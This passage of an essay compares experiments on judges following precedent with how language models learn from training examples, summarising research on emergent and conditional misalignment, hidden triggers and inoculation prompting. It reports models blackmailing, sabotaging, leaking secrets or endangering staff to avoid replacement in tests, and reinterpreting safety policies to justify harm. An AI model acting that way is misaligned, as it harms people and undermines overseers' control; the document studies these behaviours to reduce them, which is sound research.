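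The Chinese result is surprising because China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite past decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases. Most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. Yet the judges in the experiment followed the precedent, and they spent 13 percent of their time reading it, compared with 4 percent reading statutes. Only 29 percent of them mentioned it in their reasons, whereas American judges had cited precedents that had no visible effect on their decisions.

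A result from one country out of seven calls for caution, because if precedent had no effect anywhere, the probability that at least one country would pass the 0.05 threshold is about 30 percent (1 − 0.95⁷). The Chinese difference is larger than that threshold requires, and Liu and colleagues call it highly significant, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. If the result holds up, it refutes the causal version of the no-constraint claim. It also suggests that the weakness of the two original precedents partly explains the null result in the United States, where no judge received the same-facts precedent.

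### A car accident under a rule or a standard

In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) removed one objection by testing 61 federal judges on a more ordinary problem, a car accident. They varied which state's court the judge was sitting in, where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic. They registered their plan in advance so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

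Suppose two Nebraska residents collide in Kansas, and a court in another state has to decide which state's law governs the claim. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident, which here is Kansas law. South Dakota uses a standard that tells the judge to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties live, so they treated Nebraska law as the correct answer in South Dakota.

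Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 percent of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half the time. This gap may not show that rules constrain judges more than standards do, because a judge who always chose the law of the place of the accident would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide by the old rule.

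Comparing the judges' decisions in the two states is more informative. About 77 percent chose the law of the place of the accident when the forum's law required it, and more than half chose it when the forum's law pointed to a different law. Changing the governing law therefore changed the decision of fewer than 27 judges in 100. With about thirty judges in each group, this difference is hard to tell from chance, and the published abstract reports at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that rules constrain more. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft had claimed stronger evidence for rules.

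The judges showed no sign of favoring the more sympathetic party, but they leaned somewhat toward plaintiffs in general. The 2021 draft reports that many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. This fits the Core Claim better than the war-crimes result does. Oliphant and Llewellyn expected judges to respond to a type of situation, such as an injured person asking for compensation, rather than to the personal appeal of a particular litigant.

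### Law students

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares how 31 American judges and 91 students from elite law schools decided the same war-crimes appeal. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant but not with the precedent, and the reverse was true of the students. The groups also read the documents in different patterns and gave different kinds of reasons.

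The precedents influenced the students, so a defect in the materials cannot alone explain the judges' indifference. This result fits rather well with Llewellyn's remark that a skillful judge can free himself from precedent that binds an unskillful one. A student who finds a sentence about specific direction in one of the court's earlier opinions may simply apply it, while a judge with twenty years' experience will notice that the sentence was unnecessary to the decision.

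But skill explains only why the judges were free to ignore the precedent, not why they treated the Croat better. Students may also have suppressed their sympathies because they are used to professors grading them on legal analysis, or because they had never sent anybody to prison. The comparison can't separate the effect of skill from the effects of age, career and the habit of taking responsibility for a result.

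### What the laboratory leaves out

The precedents in the war-crimes experiments were all horizontal, meaning that they came from the court on which the judges imagined themselves sitting. A court of last resort can usually depart from its own decisions. Spamann and colleagues accept that vertical precedent, which comes from a higher court, often settles cases. They write that every American court has respected *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court held that same-sex couples have a right to marry, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. But they add that lower courts also feared reversal and that everybody agreed on what the case stood for, so it is a poor test of what precedent does when those conditions are absent.

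The judges also had no audience in the laboratory. Spamann recorded no names and promised to destroy any handwritten answers after transcribing them. No colleague had to join the opinion, and no newspaper would report it. If Barber is right that precedent gets much of its force from the expectations of other lawyers, it should have little effect in these conditions. The experiments may therefore measure how precedent affects judges when nobody is watching, which is not the usual situation of an appellate judge. Most of Llewellyn's steadying factors, such as group decision and published reasons, were missing or weak.

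Several judges struggled with the time limit. One American judge wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Another deferred to the trial court for lack of time and warned that the result "could have been completely different" with a normal period of review. In at least three other cases, the judge seems to have entered the wrong decision, since the written reasons support the opposite one. The experimenters also made an error in the prosecution's brief, which stated that *Šainović* had "required" specific direction when the decision had rejected it. The next lines quoted the decision correctly, and the experimenters saw no sign that the error misled anyone.

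Spamann and colleagues answer that single judges often decide real cases on a limited record in about an hour. They add that the car-accident experiment found little effect of law in an American case. The second point weakens the objection about unfamiliar law but does not address the objection about the missing audience, because judges in both experiments could ignore the law without consequence.

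### Giving the cases to language models

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. GPT-4o therefore resembled the students more than the judges. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes two of the attempts. In one, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in the other, they told it to consider sympathy. It still followed the precedent, and when it mentioned sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's "architecture",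 but an experiment that varies only the prompt can't establish that. Developers train models to treat people of different nationalities alike, which might have the same effect.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran next tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on the car accident case. Posner described the result in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the choice-of-law rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges had been inconsistent and sometimes misunderstood the facts or the law.

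So precedent and other legal rules can have a strong causal effect on a decision-maker that has no career to protect and no fear of reversal. That refutes the no-constraint claim for these models, though the claim was about judges. The perfect score is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be from sixty-one judges with different histories, because sixty-one runs of one model are samples from a single system. Lax and Rader's point about correlated votes applies here in an extreme form. If the runs are perfectly correlated, any number of them provides no more evidence than one run about how AI systems in general decide. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, although those models learned from much of the same text.

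One advantage of testing models is that the same model can decide both versions of a case in separate sessions, with nothing carried over from the first. A judge who has decided the Croat's appeal can't approach the Serb's as a new case, so the experimenters had to compare different judges. With a model, researchers can measure the effect of a precedent or a defendant on that one model, and they can repeat the comparison until chance has almost no effect on the result.

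A model's explanations may be as unreliable as a judge's. Posner said in the lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether their decisions are based on those arguments. He also thinks that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out what moved the judges. If so, we should expect a model to give judicial-sounding reasons no matter what determined its answer. GPT-4o's reasons were at least consistent with its decisions, since its answers cited precedent and changing the precedent changed the result.

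### Is a departure from the rule a mistake?

Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and they lean toward the view that this made it a worse judge. In their summary, they treat judges' departures from strict rules as an essential feature of judging. In his lecture, Posner asked whether anybody would want law students as judges.

This argument treats two things the judges did as one. They gave little weight to a precedent that they could fairly distinguish or call a dictum, and they treated the Serb more harshly than the Croat. Good judges can do the first, but the second is much harder to defend, because no plausible view of aiding and abetting makes a general's guilt depend on whether he is unpleasant or remorseful. Judges may properly consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but these judges were deciding guilt.

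The prosecution had conceded that the Serb had not wanted the killings, so a judge who relied on his hateful remark was deciding a question that the parties had taken out of the case. Without that concession, an ordinary trial judge could treat the remark as evidence that he had wanted the killings, which would bear on whether he had directed his help at them.

The praise for GPT-4o is also doubtful. Seven of the nine judges who discussed *Vasiljević* gave a legal reason for not following it. If they were entitled not to follow it, then following it was one permissible choice, and GPT-4o was no more accurate than they were for making that choice. The experiment shows that GPT-4o responded to precedent, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the precedent's scope.

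In the car-accident case, "error" is easiest to justify for Wyoming, where a judge either applies the law of the place of the accident or doesn't. South Dakota's standard is less clear. It comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law, which applies the law of the place of injury in personal injury cases unless another state has a closer connection. A judge who stayed with the law of the place of injury may have weighed the connections badly, but she did not disobey a clear instruction. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, though it concedes that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. A model that always reaches the textbook answer under a standard might never use that discretion.

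One way to tell judgment from error is to ask whether the judge could state her reason openly. A judge could write that a dictum doesn't bind her, or that an accident is more closely connected with the place where it happened, and other lawyers could criticize the argument. None of the judges wrote that the Croat should go free because he was sorry, which suggests that they would not have accepted his remorse as a reason, whatever effect it had on them.

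### When the parties dispute what the precedent means

A model that follows a clear precedent may behave differently when lawyers disagree about how far the precedent extends. The war-crimes experiment already involves some disagreement of this kind, because each set of briefs contains an argument for avoiding the precedent. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o's conditions as nearly identical to the judges'. If the model received both sides' arguments, it followed the precedent even though one side had given it a respectable argument for not following it.

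But the experiment changed the briefs along with the precedent. Whichever side the precedent favored had a paragraph added to its brief saying that the new decision had "laid to rest" any doubt. A model, or a student, might have responded more to that confident paragraph than to the decision itself. To separate the two, a researcher could keep *Vasiljević* in the file and change only the argument about its scope. In one version the prosecution would explain at length why the passage is a dictum, and in another it would barely mention the point. If the model's decisions changed, it would be following whichever lawyer argued better.

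Giving a model a summary of a precedent creates a related problem, because the person who writes the summary can decide the new case even if the model follows the summary perfectly. Someone who summarizes the bicycle case as making businesses pay for property they carelessly lose has chosen the broad reading, and the restaurant with the free cloakroom will lose the coat case. If they limit the rule to businesses that charge for their services, the restaurant may win. A fair test would have to supply the full opinion and check whether the model reads it the same way when the new facts make one reading more attractive.

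The two legal problems Posner and Saran used are also narrow. One is whether a crime has an additional element, and the other is which of two states' laws applies. Coan and Surden (2025), writing about AI and constitutional law, list features that set constitutional interpretation apart, including the age of the text, the difficulty of amending it and its "glittering generalities". Precedents that interpret such phrases leave more room for dispute than Wyoming's rule about car accidents. A model's perfect record on that rule gives little reason to expect it would have agreed with either side in 2007 about whether Roberts could distinguish the Court's earlier decision on election advertising.

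## What the skepticism predicts about steering AI with worked examples

AI developers use worked examples in much the way courts use precedents. The examples, which pair a situation with the desired response, are one way to prepare a model for requests that nobody foresaw. If a precedent leaves later judges some choice about how far it extends, a worked example may leave a model the same choice.

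### How an example reaches a model

The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A developer who wants polite refusals can write three before the user's question. The model tends to continue the pattern, and the effect ends with the conversation. In a retrieval system, software compares each new request with a collection of past cases and gives the model only the most similar ones.

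In fine-tuning, the developer instead adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstrated responses more probable. When the model later answers a user, the examples are not in its input and can affect the answer only through whatever dispositions the training produced.

Developers also combine examples with written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, trains a model to prefer the answers that best fit a list of principles. Examples can show what a word such as "fair" requires in a given situation.

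### An ex-partner's address

Suppose a user tells an assistant that his ex-partner has moved and stopped answering his messages, and asks it to find her new home address. The assistant declines, and a developer adds the exchange to the training set.

Suppose a worked example shows an assistant refusing to give a user the home address of a former partner who has stopped answering him. A strict rule and a loose rule would both produce this refusal, and both are bad lessons to draw from it. Under the strict rule, the assistant withholds only the home address, so it may tell the same man which gym she goes to on Tuesday evenings. Under the loose rule, it refuses to help anyone locate anybody, so it can't tell a patient where her dentist's office is.

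The developer then adds a second example, in which a user asks for the office address of his ex-partner's lawyer and the assistant gives it. This example rules out the loose lesson and settles the request about the dentist, whose office is no more private than the lawyer's. The gym is still an open question, because the developer may have wanted to protect only people's homes, or their private lives in general.

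Finally, the developer adds a reason to the first example: the woman had cut off contact, and the address would have let the user find her anyway. In the table, "open" means that sensible readings lead to different answers.

| New request | Strict lesson | Loose lesson | Both examples | Both examples and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ex's home address, in the same circumstances | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
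| The gym the ex goes to | Help | Decline | Open | Decline |
| A dentist's office | Help | Decline | Help | Help |
| The home of a school friend the user lost touch with | Help | Decline | Open | Open |
| An ex's home address, to deliver court papers | Decline | Decline | Open | Open |

The reason settles the gym case but not the case of the school friend, who never cut off contact. A reason for declining one request doesn't imply that the assistant should grant every request it doesn't cover.

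The user with the court papers is distinguishing the first example. A judge could ask him to prove that the lawsuit exists. An assistant usually has only his word, so a dishonest user can learn what to type from any exception it recognizes. Frank made the same complaint about precise rules and dishonest witnesses.

### Three predictions

The indeterminacy claim suggests that examples alone will not determine how far a model extends them, so something else will. The Core Claim suggests that the reasons a developer attaches to the examples, or that the model gives for its own answers, may not be what drives the model's behavior. Oliphant's program suggests that a record of a model's behavior in different types of situation will predict what it does better than the rules it was meant to learn.

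The prediction about scope needs a qualification. Logic may permit many readings of the address example, but a developer could live with that if every model extended it in the same way. The problem is harder if models extend the same examples differently, or in ways that no person would expect.

### One set of examples, several lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about scope almost directly. They first trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents explaining an assistant's preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences.

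The first copy then preferred affordable art, transportation and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less consistently, so the conversations also had an effect. The researchers chose the preferences because they were ambiguous, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training data is this ambiguous. It does show that identical examples can produce two different values, depending on what the model learned before.

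*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a more alarming case, in which fine-tuning on insecure code could change a model's conduct in unrelated conversations. In the training examples, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Models trained on these examples sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They behaved as if the examples had taught them to harm people, though a strict reader would have learned only to write bad code.

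Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, meaning they did not start to behave harmfully in other conversations. The researchers attributed this to the teaching purpose, which accounts for the code without any bad intent. In legal terms, the purpose was a material fact, because changing it changed the lesson that the same code supported.

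The contrast is weaker than it first appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero with or without the note. So the teaching purpose seems to have limited GPT-4.1's misalignment to requests that mention teaching, rather than preventing it. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent.

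Other models differ more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the original finding in twelve open-weight models, which found consistent misalignment in only two. Another study it cites found misalignment rates well under 1 percent, though the teaching version's rate was still significantly higher than the untrained model's. In the paper's own experiments, the measured rates did not separate the two versions. These results weaken any general warning that narrow training corrupts models, but they support the prediction about scope, because how far the lesson spread depended heavily on which model was trained.

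Models can draw odd boundaries around what they learn. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It applied the lesson only to one kind of setting, but within that setting extended it to conduct unrelated to cooking. Cardozo and Bartlett also combined narrow and broad readings, but each could defend his combination to other lawyers.

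### Changing the lesson with one sentence

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a way to choose which of several possible lessons a model learns from a set of examples. In their simplest experiment, the examples were math questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and a model fine-tuned on them picked up both habits. The researchers then added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to every prompt, without changing the answers, and trained a new model. When tested without that sentence, the new model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

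Their explanation is that the added sentence makes part of the response unsurprising. This kind of fine-tuning lowers −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated response. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 on an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt calls for Spanish. Then −ln p falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to change how it answers prompts without the added sentence.

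Tan and colleagues applied the method to insecure code by adding a sentence that describes the assistant as malicious and evil. This made misaligned answers to ordinary questions much rarer. Describing the subtle coding errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. Tan and colleagues see the teaching purpose as the same kind of intervention because it also gives the model a local explanation for the bad code.

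They also found misalignment in models trained on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a preference for out-of-tune recorder solos. This is evidence against the hope that common sense will limit how a model extends an example. Lücke's answer to Stone was that people who understand a decision won't adopt perverse rules. A developer can't rely on that answer, because a lesson that connects bad recorder playing with hostility to people is about as perverse as any that Stone counted.

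### Collections of cases

If single examples leave so much open, a developer might collect many and give the model the closest ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes such a system, first released in 2023. For each new dispute, software retrieves the 15 most similar past decisions. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as inapplicable, and the system derives the outcome from the precedents. A comparison group decided the same disputes using written guidelines.

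They tested the system on comment moderation in three Reddit communities and on how two groups of people rated toxic posts. In four of the five groups, language models matched the group's actual decisions 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often with cases than with guidelines, and people did so 16.0 to 23.3 points more often. Neither people nor models improved significantly in the fifth group, a Reddit community where users ask whether they behaved badly.

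Oliphant would have liked this result, because a community's past decisions were a better guide to its standards than its stated rules. But part of the gain may come from the procedure. The model given guidelines answered once, while the model given cases answered a separate question about each precedent, and the system combined those answers. A fairer comparison would also have broken the guidelines into separate questions.

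Chen and Zhang also let the human participants give their own verdicts after marking the precedents. In the four groups where precedent had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. The participants had marked useful precedents but often decided against them. This resembles what the realists suspected of judges, although the participants were ordinary users and the groups were small. In the exceptional community, the free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points and the verdicts bound by precedent didn't, so making precedents binding is not always an improvement.

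The collection can also supply too many precedents. As the number of retrieved cases grew, the set nearly always included one with the correct outcome. Since the only possible outcomes are keep and remove, such a set will probably often include a case with the wrong outcome too. Whoever marks the precedents can then choose, as Llewellyn described, between respectable authorities that support opposite results.

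In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to show which differences between cases matter. They collected 33 requests for legal advice and asked 20 legal experts which facts affected how an AI system should respond. For a mobile game company seeking a legal strategy, the experts mentioned facts such as the states where it operated, whether children played and what data it collected. A language model then wrote variations that changed one such fact at a time, and members of the public were to rate possible responses. The paper describes how to build the collection but doesn't test whether it steers a model.

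Changing one fact at a time keeps the collection small but misses combinations. If a request has five facts that can each take three values, the original and its single changes make 11 cases (1 + 5 × 2), while all the combinations make 243 (3⁵). For 33 requests, the totals are 363 and 8,019. People may accept detailed advice when children play the game, or when the game sells location data, but object when both are true. The smaller collection would miss this objection because none of its cases combines the two facts.

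Caputo (2026) objects in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that experts choose which facts to vary before anyone else has a say. The underlying difficulty, which he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so reasoning from cases requires a view of which similarities count. Sunstein still prefers cases to grand principles, because people can agree on an outcome while disagreeing about why it is right. For example, they might all want an assistant to withhold the ex-partner's address, some to protect her safety and others to respect her choice.

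Caputo pairs Sunstein's view with alignment by cases, and Ronald Dworkin's with Constitutional AI. Dworkin's judge first discards interpretations that don't fit the past decisions, then chooses from the rest the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo likens the first step to a model learning patterns from training data, and the second to a model choosing answers by principle. He thinks the two alignment methods need each other. A model has to interpret a principle such as "do what is good for humanity" using what it has already learned. He therefore suggests that members of the public choose principles, judge invented cases under them, and explain their judgments, so that a model can learn from all three.

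This is a sensible answer to the gym and dentist examples. It will help less with the court papers, where people may agree that privacy and access to justice both matter but still disagree about the case. Caputo suggests using higher-order principles to resolve such conflicts, though these would need interpretation too. He accepts that only experiments can show whether any of these combinations improves alignment.

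### Do reasons help?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares training examples with and without reasons. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave it a strong goal and a chance to achieve it unethically. Fine-tuning the model on about ten thousand similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. With examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

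The gap stayed about the same when the researchers made the sets equal in size. But the better examples came from a model with extra instructions, and those instructions may have changed more than the amount of reasoning. So the experiment supports using examples with good explanations over examples of good conduct alone, though it doesn't isolate what the explanations added.

In a third set of examples, the user faces the dilemma. He could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and he asks the assistant for advice, which it gives thoughtfully. Kutasov and colleagues found that this set reduced misconduct about as much as the situations that resembled the tests, with one twenty-eighth of the text. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with access to the relevant section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it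 wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate after training was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

Anthropic uses the constitution both as a text for Claude to learn and as a standard for writing examples. It trains Claude on documents about the constitution, on example answers to hard questions, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic's method resembles Caputo's combination of principles and cases, except that Claude writes the cases instead of the public. If Claude misreads a section, it can repeat the mistake in thousands of examples.

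The experiments by Li and colleagues also support combining principles with examples. They tested whether an AI agent handling a company's email would leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about the intended principles, and then on examples, cut the misconduct rate from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With far more examples, however, the second model did almost as well without the documents, so a long enough line of cases may make up for a missing statement of principle.

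Like reasons, detailed subrules can help. The same researchers compared three documents built on the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that also explained the values behind them, and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. A developer could therefore settle the question about the gym by explaining why the assistant protects the ex-partner or by listing gyms among the places it shouldn't disclose. The explanation is more useful when a user asks about a place nobody thought to list.

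*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on explanation alone. It trained models on documents about a charter of principles, then checked their conduct under clauses that later fine-tuning did not cover. The documents helped less in both models tested when demonstrations of those clauses were replaced with the same amount of description. Some of the apparent success of teaching principles may therefore come from examples in the text that states them.

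### Are the stated reasons the ones that operate?

The cheese experiment counts against a strong form of the skepticism. The researchers changed only the reason in the documents, and the models' later preferences changed to match it, so a developer's stated reason can change a model's preferences. The experiment doesn't show that a model responds to the meaning of every reason in its training.

Dubiński and colleagues found a failure of this kind. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. The instruction was meant to explain the answers away. Without it, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But some did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. For those models, the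 wording of the instruction had become a cue for the persona, regardless of its meaning.

A model may also cite a rule while acting against its purpose. When Li and colleagues trained models on the document with the rules alone, the models sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions, at rates of 20 percent in one model and 6 percent in the other. Adding explanations of the rules' purposes lowered the rates to 2 percent and zero, while adding subrules lowered them to 12 and 2 percent. The realists would recognize the practice of reaching a bad result and supporting it with an official text, but their skepticism would not have led them to expect that a better explanation of the text could nearly eliminate it.

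These figures come from reading what the models wrote, so they can't show whether the misused policy caused the harmful action or was only cited to justify it. Training on good explanations lowered misconduct rates, but those rates have the same limitation, because a model that later explains its action well may still have acted for some other reason.

Researchers can test this by changing the facts, as experimenters did with judges. Suppose the assistant says it withheld the address because the ex-partner had cut off contact. A researcher can submit the same request, except that the ex-partner has now invited the user to visit and he has lost her address. If the assistant still declines and gives the same explanation, that explanation doesn't account for its decision. The researcher can also change a fact that the explanation leaves out, such as the user's gender, and see whether the answer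 changes.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. No sensible rule would make the name relevant to whether sabotage is wrong, but it affected the model's behavior, much as the general's character affected the judges in the war-crimes experiment. The researchers suspect that under another name the model relied less on its safety training and more on stories about AI in its earlier training data.

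### Why the type of situation matters

Anthropic's experience with the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, fits Oliphant's approach well. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversation, which had been enough for models that mostly chatted but not for agents that could send email and use other tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to this gap. Sorting the models' behavior by type of situation could have revealed it, but someone who read only the principles behind the training would have expected the same conduct in both settings.

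Adding tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misconduct, even though the requests had not changed and the tools were useless for them. A lawyer would call the tools immaterial, but they apparently helped mark the situation as one where the model's safety training applied.

Good behavior in one type of situation is therefore weak evidence about another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Dubiński and colleagues found an even sharper divide in GPT-4o after training it on a mix of 90 percent insecure code examples and 10 percent helpful conversation. Less than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 25 percent when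 the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

A test that samples ordinary requests can miss such behavior. Suppose one request in a hundred resembles the training data, and 7.1 percent of the answers to those requests are misaligned. The overall rate is 0.071 percent, so a tester who tries a thousand random requests has about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.99929¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49). A tester who knows to try requests that resemble the training data, and tries a hundred of them, has less than one chance in a thousand of seeing none (0.929¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0006).

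The prediction about behavior holds up if the tester knows which types of situation to examine. Oliphant could find his types by thinking about commerce, but few people would guess that a request for Python formatting bears on whether an assistant is honest. A developer has to discover the model's categories by experiment, and finding no problems in familiar categories may create false confidence.

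Written principles can still be useful if the prediction holds, because training a model on them can change what it does, as the experiments with reasons show. But until somebody has tested the model, the principles are poor evidence of how it will behave.

### Training changes the reader

The comparison with precedent works best for examples in a prompt. A model with the address example in its prompt can consult the text, compare its facts with those of a new request, and explain why the request differs. The model also has dispositions that the example did not create. A judge with a precedent is in much the same position, and so was GPT-4o when it decided the war-crimes appeal.

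The comparison with judges fails for fine-tuning, because training on an example changes the dispositions with which the model will read everything else, whereas a judge brings her existing dispositions to a precedent. A model fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving dangerous medical advice, though its training examples had nothing to do with medicine. A judge who reads a badly reasoned decision about a lost coat may apply it too broadly, but it won't change how she behaves in unrelated matters.

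Precedents may train judges too, as the English reports presumably trained Kent, but they do so slowly, and a judge can still return to an old case, notice that she has misunderstood it, and distinguish it. A fine-tuned model has no copy of the example to return to unless somebody supplies one. The developer must then work out what the example justifies by deciding what she meant by it and checking whether the model's conduct agrees.

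The developer also has powers that no court has. The realists took judges' dispositions as given and tried to predict their decisions. Anthropic's researchers suspected that Claude had learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in a dramatic story, so they wrote and trained on new stories, and misconduct fell. Li's team could give two copies of one model different reasons for the same examples and compare the results. If the model learns the wrong lesson from the address example, a developer can add the lawyer's office, state the reason, retrain from the same starting point and test again.

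The same arrangement removes a safeguard that Cardozo counted on, the variety among judges. A litigant who gets an eccentric trial judge can appeal to other judges, but a company may run one model in millions of conversations. If that model has learned to treat a gym differently from a home, it can make the same mistake for every user who asks where an ex-partner spends her Tuesday evenings.
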